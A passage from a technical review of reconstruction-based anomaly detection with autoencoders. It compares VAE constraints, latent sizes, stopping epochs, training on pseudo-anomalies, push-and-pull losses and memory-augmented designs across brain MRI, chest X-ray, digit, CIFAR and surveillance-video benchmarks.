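Two VAEs with the same settings can detect damage differently because their random seeds differ. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Senellart and colleagues trained the model with β = 10 using 30 seeds, and its average precision had a standard deviation of 0.033, compared with 0.020 for the Sparse VAE. If the scores follow bell curves around the averages in the table, a random run of the β = 10 model would beat a random run of the Sparse VAE on milder damage about 10% of the time, so an engineer who trained each model only once could choose the wrong one.

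To explain the variation, Senellart and colleagues compared the codes of healthy and damaged scans. They fitted a Gaussian to each group and measured how far apart the two were with the 2-Wasserstein distance. In one dimension, for means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, this distance is

$$W = \sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

For every seed, the distance between the codes of healthy and damaged scans was at least 10 times the distance between the codes of two healthy groups, the training and validation scans. Seeds with larger distances had worse ratios, and the best models separated healthy and damaged codes least.

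Residual maps have different requirements from methods that look for anomalies in the latent space. For a residual map, the encoder should ideally give a damaged scan the same code as its healthy original. The decoder then produces the healthy brain, and the map shows the whole difference. If the code changes, the decoder either reproduces some of the damage or alters healthy parts of the brain, and both make the map less accurate.

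A detector that scores the codes needs those of abnormal images to be far from those of normal ones. In *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) train a VAE to pack the codes of normal images into a small region. They score a new image by the average distance from its code to the three nearest training codes. Their method outperformed existing ones at finding unusual landscapes in images from a Mars rover and odd-looking galaxies. But it scores the whole image, so it can't show a doctor which part of a brain is damaged. Engineers therefore have to decide which kind of score they want before choosing how to constrain the latent space.

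### No difference on real patients

Senellart and colleagues also tested the models on 50 healthy people and 50 patients with Alzheimer's disease. Each person's score was the average size of the normalised residuals over the whole scan. All models had a ROC-AUC between 0.806 and 0.81, and none was significantly better than the others.

One possible reason is that averaging over the whole brain hides differences in how precisely the models locate damage. Another is that real disease differs from simulated disease. The real scans have no outlines of the damaged areas, so Senellart and colleagues could not measure average precision on them. The trade-off is well supported for simulated damage, but there is no evidence yet that a more constrained VAE helps with real patients.

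### How many latent dimensions?

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, use information theory to argue for a small latent space. The entropy $H$ is the amount of information in a variable, and the mutual information $I$ is the amount that one variable carries about another. Let $X_n$ be a healthy image, $X_a$ the same image with a lesion, and $Z$ the code. The ideal autoencoder satisfies

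$$I(X_n;Z)=H(X_n) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(X_a;Z)=H(X_n)$$

The code should hold everything needed to describe the healthy image and nothing about the lesion. Training on healthy images enforces only the first condition. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the entropy of the codes until it matches that of the healthy data.

Suppose healthy images need 20 bits and a lesion needs another 10. A 30-bit code has room for both, but a 20-bit code can't describe both completely. The smaller code could still describe the lesion and omit some healthy anatomy, because the encoder has never learned which to drop. Matching the code's size to the entropy of healthy images therefore removes spare capacity but doesn't guarantee that the encoder will omit the lesion.

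Cai and colleagues also dispute the "identical shortcut" that You and colleagues reported. In their autoencoder, one layer reduces $D$ features to $d$ numbers and the next expands them back to $D$ features. They prove that these layers can't copy every input if $d$ is less than $D/2$, but any $d$ below $D$ is enough, because the product of the two layers' matrices has rank at most $d$ and copying every input requires rank $D$. But a network that can't copy every input can still copy many anomalies, and Cai and colleagues observed that theirs reconstructed some abnormal regions.

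The experiments covered latent dimensions from 1 to 128 on two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain scans made with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The autoencoder's loss had no KL term. The table shows the ROC-AUC for whole images.

| Latent dimension | X-rays (RSNA) | X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain MRI (Brain Tumor) | Brain MRI (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
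| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Four latent dimensions worked best for X-rays, but on the Brain Tumor collection they gave a ROC-AUC 0.163 lower than 32 dimensions did. Cai and colleagues explain that brain MRI varies more between healthy people and between slices, so it needs more dimensions. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, also found that collections with more varied normal images tend to need more latent dimensions.

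The plain autoencoder, using the best latent dimension for each collection, had a higher ROC-AUC than a VAE with 16 latent dimensions on all four collections. Cai and colleagues gave the plain autoencoder an advantage by choosing its dimension using the test results, which they acknowledge is undesirable. The VAE was better at locating tumours in BraTS2021, with an average precision per pixel of 0.440, compared with 0.332 for the plain autoencoder. So the best model for flagging an image may not be the best for showing a doctor where the tumour is.

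Tonnaer compared VAEs with 2 and 32 latent dimensions on handwritten digits, leaving out one digit at a time as the anomaly. The anomaly score was based on the VAE objective, so it included the KL term. The smaller model almost always did better. It reconstructed anomalous digits as familiar ones, while the larger model reproduced them well. With 7 as the anomaly, the larger model's scores for normal and anomalous digits overlapped almost completely.

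The smaller model's reconstructions were blurry, but this did not seem to harm detection. Even a two-dimensional latent space can allow out-of-bounds reconstruction, though, and in at least one other test on digits a larger latent space helped. Tonnaer also found that 32 or 64 dimensions clearly outperformed 2 on photographs of 3D-printed products, probably because two numbers were too few to describe the normal products.

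### When to stop training

Longer training usually lowers the error on the training data, but after a while the error on new normal data starts to rise. Engineers normally keep the version from the epoch with the lowest validation error. In *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024) tested whether this version is also the best at finding anomalies. They trained plain autoencoders on MRI slices from 720 healthy people and tested them on slices from 80 others, with and without an added disc of uniform brightness.

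The codes were grids that ranged from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 positions, with 32 numbers at each position. The smallest grid separated normal slices from altered ones best. Its reconstructions resembled a rough average brain, while the two largest grids preserved the disc.

In this study, the final epoch, number 100, gave higher scores for locating the discs than the earlier epoch with the lowest validation loss, and the highest scores overall. Senellart and colleagues cite the study as evidence for the opposite, that models from early in training detect anomalies better. In the abstract of the study's journal version, published in December 2025, Huijben and colleagues again attribute their best result to two "well-converged" models.

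By the final epoch, the 2 by 2 model had overfitted, with much higher errors on new healthy slices than on training slices. Yet its reconstructions looked better, and it replaced the disc with healthy-looking tissue. But it also changed the folds of the brain, which caused errors as large as those at the disc, so an absolute error map did not show the disc clearly.

Other ways of comparing the images worked better. One is the contrast part of the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of image quality. In each window of 7 by 7 pixels, it compares the standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_{\hat{x}}$ of the input and the reconstruction:

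$$c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{\hat{x}}+C}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+C}$$

with $C=0.0009$. Inside a uniform disc, $\sigma_x$ is 0. If the reconstruction has some texture there, with $\sigma_{\hat{x}}=0.1$, then $c$ is only 0.08, and the anomaly score $1-c$ is 0.92. Folds in slightly wrong places still have a similar contrast, so they score much lower.

Huijben and colleagues combined this measure with LPIPS, which compares features from a pretrained image classifier, and averaged the maps of two models. The combination located the discs with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.26 and 0.15 for the two models' absolute errors. But a contrast measure is especially good at finding uniform discs. The combination scored only 0.18 on thin black stripes, and Huijben and colleagues did not test it on real disease.

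Stopping early can still make sense in other situations. In the experiment by You and colleagues, detection peaked and then fell as the network learned to copy defects. Anomalies in the training data can also make detection worse as training continues. For such data, *Stop Here* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose the stopping epoch without labels. The method combines the density of the original data with the distribution of the anomaly scores, and estimated the best epoch more accurately than existing methods. The evidence does not support a general rule to stop early or late.

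### What autoencoders learn from healthy images

Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022), in *What do we learn?*, found a similar conflict between detail and detection in chest X-rays. Autoencoders with few layers kept a detailed spatial code and copied diseased areas along with healthy ones. Deeper networks learned what a healthy chest looks like and did not reproduce the disease, but they lost details such as the ribs, which caused large errors in healthy areas.

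They trained several models on 8,154 healthy X-rays and tested them on images of patients with COVID-19 or lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. In the table, an SSIM of 1 would mean that the model reconstructed healthy images perfectly.

| Model | SSIM, healthy | ROC-AUC, COVID-19 | ROC-AUC, lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a spatial code | 0.949 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| VAE | 0.752 | 0.448 | 0.397 |
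| β-VAE | 0.613 | 0.774 | 0.696 |
| MorphAEus | 0.839 | 0.868 | 0.839 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.826 |

The β-VAE reconstructed healthy images worse than the VAE but detected disease much better, the same trade-off seen in the brain scans. The trade-off did not hold across different kinds of model. The VAE was worse than the spatial autoencoder at both tasks, and the denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove added noise, was the best at reconstruction and at detecting COVID-19. An engineer who tightens or loosens one design therefore faces the trade-off, but switching to a different design can improve both reconstruction and detection.

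MorphAEus, the researchers' own design, first produces an image of a plausible healthy chest from a small code, then shifts and stretches it to match the patient's anatomy. A penalty limits these changes so that they do not reproduce the disease. Without the shifting and stretching, the ROC-AUC for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.868 to 0.734.

Some of the denoising autoencoder's advantage may come from the test images. Many "normal" X-rays contain text or implanted medical devices, which MorphAEus removes and then flags as anomalies. The denoising autoencoder copies them, so they do not cause false alarms. But it also copied a severe opacity that covered almost a whole lung, because the disease did not resemble the noise it had learned to remove.

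### Choosing a model without labelled anomalies

Choosing the model with the lowest validation error would have selected β = 1, which had the worst detection in the table of brain-scan results. A model that copied every input would have an even lower error. Validation error is still useful for ruling out models that are too constrained, such as Tonnaer's two-dimensional VAE for 3D-printed products.

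A better approach is to set a limit on the error on healthy scans, then use simulated anomalies to choose among the models that meet it. If an engineer accepted an error up to 10% above the lowest in the brain-scan table, every model except β = 50 would qualify, and the engineer would choose the Sparse VAE based on the simulated damage. The engineer should add the damage to held-out healthy scans and compare averages over several seeds.

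The choice then depends on how realistic the simulated anomalies are. Discs, stripes and reduced sugar uptake may each favour a different model, so it is safer to simulate several kinds of damage and avoid models that fail on any of them. If there are a few real labelled anomalies, they are most useful as a final test, since the changes that improved Senellart and colleagues' results on simulated damage made no measurable difference on real patients.

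## Handwritten digits: training on altered normal examples

Engineers can use simulated anomalies to train an autoencoder as well as to choose one. They alter a normal example, for instance by pasting a foreign object into it, and train the network to output the original. A network that learns to undo such changes may also turn a real anomaly into something normal, which raises the reconstruction error. This usually improves detection, but the gains are often small and depend on how closely the alterations resemble real anomalies.

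### Denoising

The simplest alteration is random noise. A denoising autoencoder $f$ receives a normal example $x$ with noise $e$ added, and its loss compares the output with the clean example:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|f(x+e)-x\|^2$$

Copying the input is not the best solution for a network trained to remove noise, because a copy still contains the noise. Suppose the noise has variance $s^2$ in every direction and the normal data have variance $\lambda$ along a principal direction. The best linear network without a bottleneck then multiplies deviations from the mean in that direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+s^2)$. With $s^2=1$, it keeps 99% of a deviation where $\lambda=100$ but only 1% where $\lambda=0.01$. Denoising therefore suppresses deviations in directions where normal data vary little, even when the latent space is as large as the input. However, the network still reproduces an anomaly almost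 unchanged if it differs from normal data only in directions where they vary widely.

*Noise & pattern* (2025) argues for changing the objective in this way instead of shrinking the latent space. Even with a small latent space, a network still gets a lower loss for copying any input more accurately.

But a network can remove random speckle with little more than local smoothing, so it doesn't have to learn what a whole normal image looks like. In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) trained a denoising autoencoder only on handwritten 8s, and it still reconstructed 1s almost perfectly. The chest X-ray model that copied a severe lung opacity had the same weakness.

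### Pasted patches and skipped frames

In *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) used altered examples, called pseudo-anomalies, that look more like real anomalies in surveillance videos. The autoencoder reconstructs 16-frame clips. In training, one clip in five was a pseudo-anomaly, with the original clip as its target.

They made pseudo-anomalies in two ways and trained a separate network on each kind. In the first, they pasted a patch from an unrelated photograph into every frame and moved it around between frames. They blurred the edges of the patch so that the network could not detect it by a sharp border. In the second, they kept only every second, third, fourth or fifth frame, which makes people seem to move two to five times as fast.

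The reconstructions changed as intended. When someone in a test video tossed a backpack into the air, the network trained on patches replaced the backpack with background. The network trained on skipped frames reconstructed cyclists in the wrong place, as if they were moving at walking pace.

Each network also missed anomalies that did not resemble the alterations it was trained on. The patch network had trouble with a skateboarder who stood out mainly by speed because the board was almost invisible. The skipped-frame network had trouble with a person pushing a stroller at a normal pace. Both networks failed on a very thin bicycle.

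*Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection* (2021) instead trains the network to have a high reconstruction error on the fake examples. This penalises good copies but doesn't specify what the network should output, whereas using the clean original as the target specifies the correct output for every example.

### Noise from a second network

Skipped frames make sense only for video, and pasted patches only for images. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, therefore trained a second network to produce the alteration. This generator receives a normal example $x$ and outputs noise $r$. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is

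$$\|f(x+r)-(x+r)\|^2 - \lambda\|r\|^2$$

The first term is low when the autoencoder $f$ reproduces the noisy example, and the second rewards strong noise. Training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns to make large changes that the autoencoder still reproduces, and the autoencoder then learns to remove them.

The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the generator can lower its loss by adding noise that the autoencoder removes. If the autoencoder removes the noise completely, the first term equals $\|r\|^2$ and the generator's loss is $(1-\lambda)\|r\|^2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used for video, this loss grows with the noise, so training pushes the generator away from that kind of noise and toward another. With $\lambda=10$, the value used for the CIFAR-10 photographs, more noise lowers the loss even when the autoencoder removes all of it.

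The table gives the ROC-AUC on three collections of videos. Ped2 shows a walkway where the anomalies are bicycles, carts and skateboards.

| Training | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clips only | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.713 |
| Fixed noise, best of three strengths | 0.933 | 0.821 | 0.719 |
| Learned noise | 0.946 | 0.832 | 0.732 |
| Pasted patches | 0.948 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
| Skipped frames | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.760 |

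All the alterations helped, and skipping frames worked better than learned noise on all three video collections. Many of the anomalies in these videos are things moving faster than a pedestrian, so skipping frames comes close to simulating the test anomalies. Learned noise is useful when nobody knows what anomalies to simulate. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the others as anomalies, learned noise raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.601 to 0.678, while fixed noise reached at most 0.632.

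The video results somewhat overstate performance. The 2024 figures are the best of five runs, and both studies rescale the scores within each test video so that its worst-reconstructed frame always gets the highest possible score. This rescaling helps because every test video contains an anomaly. If a camera recorded only normal scenes for a week, the same rescaling would still give a normal frame the highest score.

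### Adversarial alterations

Salehi and colleagues use gradient steps to search for a small change to each training image that moves its code as far as possible. Each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, which is 0.2 for MNIST on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original image from the altered one, and a second loss term keeps the codes of the two images close together.

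With one MNIST digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies, this method achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.959 for the denoising autoencoder. The digit 8 was the hardest normal class. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.891 to 0.924, and to 0.956 when the search also included rotations, shifts and another kind of pixel change. The network trained on 8s now turned a 1 into an 8. Part of the gain may come from stronger alterations, because the denoising autoencoder's noise never exceeded 0.1.

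The search worked better when it targeted the code than when it targeted the reconstruction error, and the reconstruction-error version gave an average of 0.964. Salehi and colleagues explain that a decoder can compensate for a shifted code, so an autoencoder's reconstructions may be stable even when its codes are not.

They also started from random noise and changed it step by step to lower the reconstruction error, much like the search Bouman and Heskes recommend for finding blind spots. The search ended at shapes that only vaguely resembled an 8 with the denoising autoencoder, but at shapes much more like real 8s with adversarial training. This suggests that the adversarially trained model gave very low errors to fewer unfamiliar images than the denoising autoencoder did.

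This training also made the detector harder to fool. However, *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) points out that Salehi and colleagues tested only attacks meant to make normal images look anomalous. An attacker would more often want to make an anomaly look normal.

### The push-and-pull objective

Denoising rewards the network for getting close to the clean example. The objective proposed by Yamaç and colleagues also penalises it for staying close to the altered one. Let $x$ be the clean example, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction of $\tilde{x}$, and $d$ the Euclidean distance. The loss is

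$$\mathcal{L}_{PP} = d(\hat{x},x) + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{x},x) - d(\hat{x},\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean example. The second, called a hinge, pushes it away from the altered example until the distance reaches a margin of $\alpha\,d(\tilde{x},x)$, so stronger alterations require larger separations. With $\alpha=0$, the second term vanishes, leaving plain denoising. The full training loss also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on unaltered examples.

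Suppose the clean example is (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and the alteration raises the first value to 0.9, so the distance between the two examples is 0.4. The table shows the loss for four reconstructions that differ only in the first value.

| First value of the reconstruction | Distance to clean | Distance to altered | Loss, α = 0 | Loss, α = 1 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (good) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
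| 0.9 (bad: copies the alteration) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (perfect) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 (overshoots) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With $\alpha=1$, the push doubles the penalty for copying but doesn't change which reconstruction is best. With $\alpha=2$, a perfect reconstruction no longer has a lower loss than one that overshoots in the opposite direction. Yamaç and colleagues still found that values of 2 or 3 worked best in their benchmarks.

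The pull alone already goes a long way if training succeeds. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(\hat{x},\tilde{x}) \ge d(\tilde{x},x) - d(\hat{x},x)$$

so a network that restores the clean example well must have a large reconstruction error on the altered one. The push matters most when the network cannot restore the clean example exactly, which is the usual case with real data.

### A second stage in the latent space

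Yamaç and colleagues then repeat the procedure on the codes. They freeze the first encoder and decoder and train a second, smaller autoencoder between them. This autoencoder receives the code of a normal example, alters it, and learns to restore the original code. The first decoder turns the restored code into an image.

They tested this with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits again. To find out which stage reacts to which digit, they measured the reconstruction error of each image and how much the second stage changed its code. They set the thresholds so that the two tests together flagged about 5% of normal images.

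| Anomalous digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by code error | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 6 | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 1 | 12% | 58% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 87% |

The first stage cannot draw the loops of an 8, so it drops them, which causes a large image error. The remaining code resembles that of a 5, so the second stage has almost nothing to correct.

The first stage can reconstruct a 1 from features of the normal digits. This is a nonlinear version of the span argument for linear autoencoders. The code of a 1 still differs from the codes of normal digits, so the second stage changes it, and many 1s come out looking like 7s. Even then, the image error is rarely large enough to flag the 1 as an anomaly, perhaps because a 1 covers so few pixels.

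Neither error detects most of the 9s. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the pixel distance itself, which is too small between a 9 and the normal digits.

### What each change added

The next table shows the ROC-AUC of the image error as Yamaç and colleagues added parts one at a time. Masking hides part of the input during training, and the sparsity penalty encourages codes in which most numbers are close to zero.

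| Model for the digits 4, 5 and 7 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Two latent dimensions (the network of Bouman and Heskes) | 0.866 |
| Nine latent dimensions | 0.893 |
| Nine, with denoising | 0.895 |
| Nine, with push and pull | 0.897 |
| The same, with a second stage | 0.909 |
| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same, with masking (full system) | 0.929 |

The push-and-pull objective on its own added 0.004, less than the variation between random seeds. The larger latent space added 0.027, over 40% of the total improvement. A second stage trained without the push-and-pull objective added nothing, because it could copy the codes. The objective is therefore useful mainly in combination with the second stage.

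The second stage helped most when the first had separated anomalies from normal digits less well. With seven digits as normal data and 1, 3 and 7 as anomalies, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.722 to 0.816. With 1 among the normal digits, it raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.921 to 0.922. The sparsity penalty helped with 4, 5 and 7 but lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.816 to 0.782 with 1, 3 and 7, so an engineer could not have known in advance whether to include it.

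The alterations in this test were random noise. In a separate test with one normal digit at a time, Yamaç and colleagues instead cut out patches, rotated them and pasted them back. Training the model to restore the original images, without the extra loss term, raised the average from 0.947 for a plain autoencoder to 0.985. Adding the term raised it to 0.994. For digits, a well-chosen alteration seems to matter more than the extra loss term.

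### When the code is too small

Results improved when the latent space grew from two to nine dimensions, contrary to the advice to keep it small. Yamaç and colleagues argue that a latent space can also be too small to hold the variety of the normal data. The network then keeps what the different kinds of normal data have in common and drops what is particular to each.

They prove this for a linear autoencoder under simplified conditions. Suppose there are $M$ equally common kinds of normal data. All of them vary along a shared direction with variance $a$, and each also varies along a direction of its own with variance $b$. Only one example in $M$ varies along any particular one of these separate directions, so its variance over the whole training set is $b/M$. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the highest variance, and it keeps the shared one first whenever

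$$a > \frac{b}{M}$$

With three kinds, $a=1$ and $b=2$, the variance across all the normal data is 1 along the shared direction and 0.67 along each kind's own direction. An autoencoder with a single latent dimension therefore keeps the shared direction, even though each kind has twice as much variance along its own. Every kind of normal data then has an average squared error of 2, while an anomaly that varies only along the shared direction has an error of 0. The advantage of keeping the shared direction grows with the number of kinds of normal data.

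Two numbers are probably too few to describe the slant, width and shape of three different digits. Tonnaer's two-dimensional VAE failed on 3D-printed products for a similar reason. Training the network to reject alterations can make a larger code safer, so engineers can make the code large enough to represent normal variety without relying on the bottleneck alone.

### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Yamaç and colleagues treated each of the ten classes as normal in turn and averaged the results.

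| Model | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| VAE | 0.583 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.690 |
| Pull only | 0.693 |
| Push and pull | 0.713 |
| Push and pull with a second stage (full system) | 0.717 |

The full system scored much higher than the VAE overall, but most of that gap comes from replacing the VAE with a plain autoencoder. The new training methods added less than 0.03 to the score of a plain autoencoder of the same design. The push contributed more than the pull here, unlike in the test on single digits. The VAE still scored higher than the full system when the normal class was birds (0.679 to 0.600) or deer (0.748 to 0.700).

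All the autoencoder results in this table benefit from labelled anomalies, which a real user would lack. Yamaç and colleagues trained the network only on normal images, but they saved it every 20 training steps and kept the version that did best on a validation set containing both normal images and anomalies. They chose $\alpha$ with the same validation set. They also used this set to select the plain autoencoder, so the comparison between the methods is fairer than the absolute scores.

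Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. The plain autoencoder in this test scored 0.690, higher than the 0.678 that Astrid and colleagues report for their learned-noise method. Their plain autoencoder scored only 0.601. Salehi and colleagues report an average of 0.717 for adversarial training, the same as the full system here, but their average excludes the five classes on which their method scored below 0.6.

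On CIFAR-100, which has more varied classes, the full system averaged 0.689. An older method that trains a classifier to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted reached 0.787. This method does not depend on pixel errors, which may explain why it does better when the anomalies are different kinds of object.

### Rejection only near the alterations

Training on altered examples guarantees a high error only near those examples. Suppose the network restores an altered example to within $p$ of the original, and no two inputs produce outputs more than $L$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. For an anomaly at distance $r$ from the altered example, the triangle inequality gives

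$$\text{error} \ge d(\tilde{x},x) - p - (1+L)\,r$$

With an alteration of 0.4, $p=0.05$ and $L=1$, the guarantee disappears at $r=0.175$, less than half the size of the alteration. Beyond that distance, the error may be high or low. Yamaç and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds only near the alterations used in training. Rejection can extend beyond the guaranteed range, as it did for rain and underwater scenes in the test on degraded photographs.

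Training on real anomalies has a similar limit, since it helps unevenly with kinds of anomaly missing from the training data. In *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023) trained an autoencoder on 8s as normal data and 100 labelled examples of 1, 3, 5 and 9 as anomalies. The target for each anomaly was its photographic negative, which makes the reconstruction error as large as possible. The ROC-AUC for 1s rose from 0.278 to 0.985. Among digits missing from training, it rose from 0.928 to 0.992 for 7s, which the network also turned into negatives, but only from 0.953 to 0.970 for 6s.

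One response is to alter the normal examples in many ways. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) combines several rules for making artificial anomalies, because a single rule covers few possible anomalies and can bias the detector. *Anomaly Factory 3D* (2026), which deforms 3D shapes, found that adding more types of deformation consistently improved detection. *Noise & pattern* recommends altering only part of an image and varying the shape, texture and opacity of the change. *ASTER* (2026) trains a network to generate artificial anomalies in the latent space of time series. These anomalies helped its classifier even though they were very similar to one another.

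But adding artificial anomalies does not always help an autoencoder. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) added random artificial anomalies to the training data of several detectors that were also trained on some real ones. Detectors built as classifiers generally improved, but one that starts from an autoencoder improved on only 9 of 24 categories of unknown anomalies, possibly because the artificial examples diluted what it had learned from the real ones.

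The engineer also has to decide how strong, how large and how frequent the alterations should be. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that these settings determine whether the method works, and that labelled anomalies for tuning them are usually unavailable. *Video Anomaly Detection via Spatio-Temporal Pseudo-Anomaly Generation* (2023) adds that every generator of artificial anomalies has biases, whereas the forms of real anomalies can't all be listed in advance. A factory's model trained on simulated scratches may detect scratches very well but still accurately reconstruct an image of a product with a missing screw, and so fail to flag the defect.

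## Limiting what the model can output: stored examples and normalisation

Training on altered examples guarantees a high reconstruction error only near the alterations. Two other designs restrict what an autoencoder can reconstruct, and neither requires an engineer to think of anomalies in advance. A memory-augmented autoencoder builds every reconstruction from stored prototypes of normal codes. A normalised autoencoder searches during training for inputs it reconstructs too well and raises their error.

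### Building reconstructions from stored codes

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, place a memory between the encoder and the decoder. It holds $N$ codes $m_1,\dots,m_N$, called items, which training adjusts together with the rest of the network until they represent typical normal data. For an input with code $z$, the network gives each item a weight based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

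$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,m_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(z,m_j))}$$

The network then sets small weights to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and passes the weighted average of the items to the decoder in place of $z$. Gong and colleagues recommend a cut-off between $1/N$ and $3/N$, and they add a small loss term that favours using few items.

For example, suppose the memory holds the items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the cut-off is 1/3, and a normal input has the code (0.8, 0.6). Its similarities to the items are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8, and their exponentials are 2.23, 1.82 and 0.45. Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. The last is below the cut-off and becomes zero. Rescaling the other two gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the decoder receives (0.55, 0.45). The table also includes two anomalies.

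| Input | Code | Final weights | Code that the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Anomaly A | (0, −1) | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| Anomaly B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The memory replaces A's code with a very different one, so the reconstruction is likely to be poor. B's code lies halfway between two stored items and passes through unchanged.

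A weighted average of the stored items always lies between them, so the decoder's outputs stay within a limited region. Very distant inputs therefore always have large reconstruction errors, as with sigmoid units. In the thermometer example, a network with stored items for 15 and 25 degrees and a linear decoder could not output 100 degrees.

### Results on digits, photographs and video

Gong and colleagues compared their design with the same autoencoder without a memory. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they treated one class at a time as normal and averaged the results. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

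| Data | No memory | Memory without cut-off or extra loss | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Avenue | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

The full design was better on all five, but the gains were small. A VAE of similar size scored 0.964 on MNIST and 0.573 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the plain autoencoder. On Ped2, a plain autoencoder with a penalty on large code values also reached 0.929, so about half of the gain there did not require a memory. The method also worked on network traffic records, raising precision from 0.933 to 0.963.

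After training on 5s, the memory-augmented network reconstructed a 9 as a 5 of similar shape, as intended, while the plain autoencoder reproduced the 9.

### Ten items instead of 2,000

For video, Gong and colleagues used 2,000 items. Park, Noh and Ham (2020), in *Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, used only ten and added two loss terms. One pulls each code towards its nearest item. The other, called the separateness loss, keeps the items apart. If a code is at distance $d_1$ from its nearest item and $d_2$ from the second nearest, this loss is

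$$\max(0,\; d_1 - d_2 + 1)$$

It is zero only when the nearest item is closer than the second nearest by at least 1.

On Ped2, adding the memory alone raised the ROC-AUC from 0.864 to 0.869, then adding the separateness loss raised it to 0.893, and the complete method reached 0.902. A version that predicts the next frame improved from 0.943 to 0.970. The plain autoencoder that Gong and colleagues tested had reached 0.917 on Ped2, so the choice of network can matter more than the memory.

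The decoder in this version receives the original code as well as the mixture, so the memory limits the output less strictly. Some of the benefit comes from the anomaly score, which is the reconstruction error plus the distance from each code to its nearest memory item. With reconstruction error alone, the ROC-AUC was 0.890.

Park and colleagues also update the memory items during use so that the memory can adapt to changes such as different lighting. They skip frames with high reconstruction error to avoid storing anomalies, but an anomaly that the network reconstructs well would pass this check and could become part of the memory.

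*Re Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection* (2021), a reproduction study, found that the published code covered only the prediction version with a memory, so the reproduction team had to adapt that code for the other comparisons.

### Anomalies that a memory can still reproduce

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated mixture of items can still reconstruct an anomaly, so they remove small weights. Their formula makes it difficult to separate small weights from large ones, because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. With 2,000 items, no weight can exceed about 0.4% before the cut. Even at the strictest recommended cut-off, $3/N$, up to 457 items could remain in one mixture.

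In the video network, each mixture also describes only one small part of the clip. The memory can restrict what each part looks like, but not how the parts combine. An unfamiliar object made of familiar edges and surfaces could therefore still have a low error, as in the street-scene codec.

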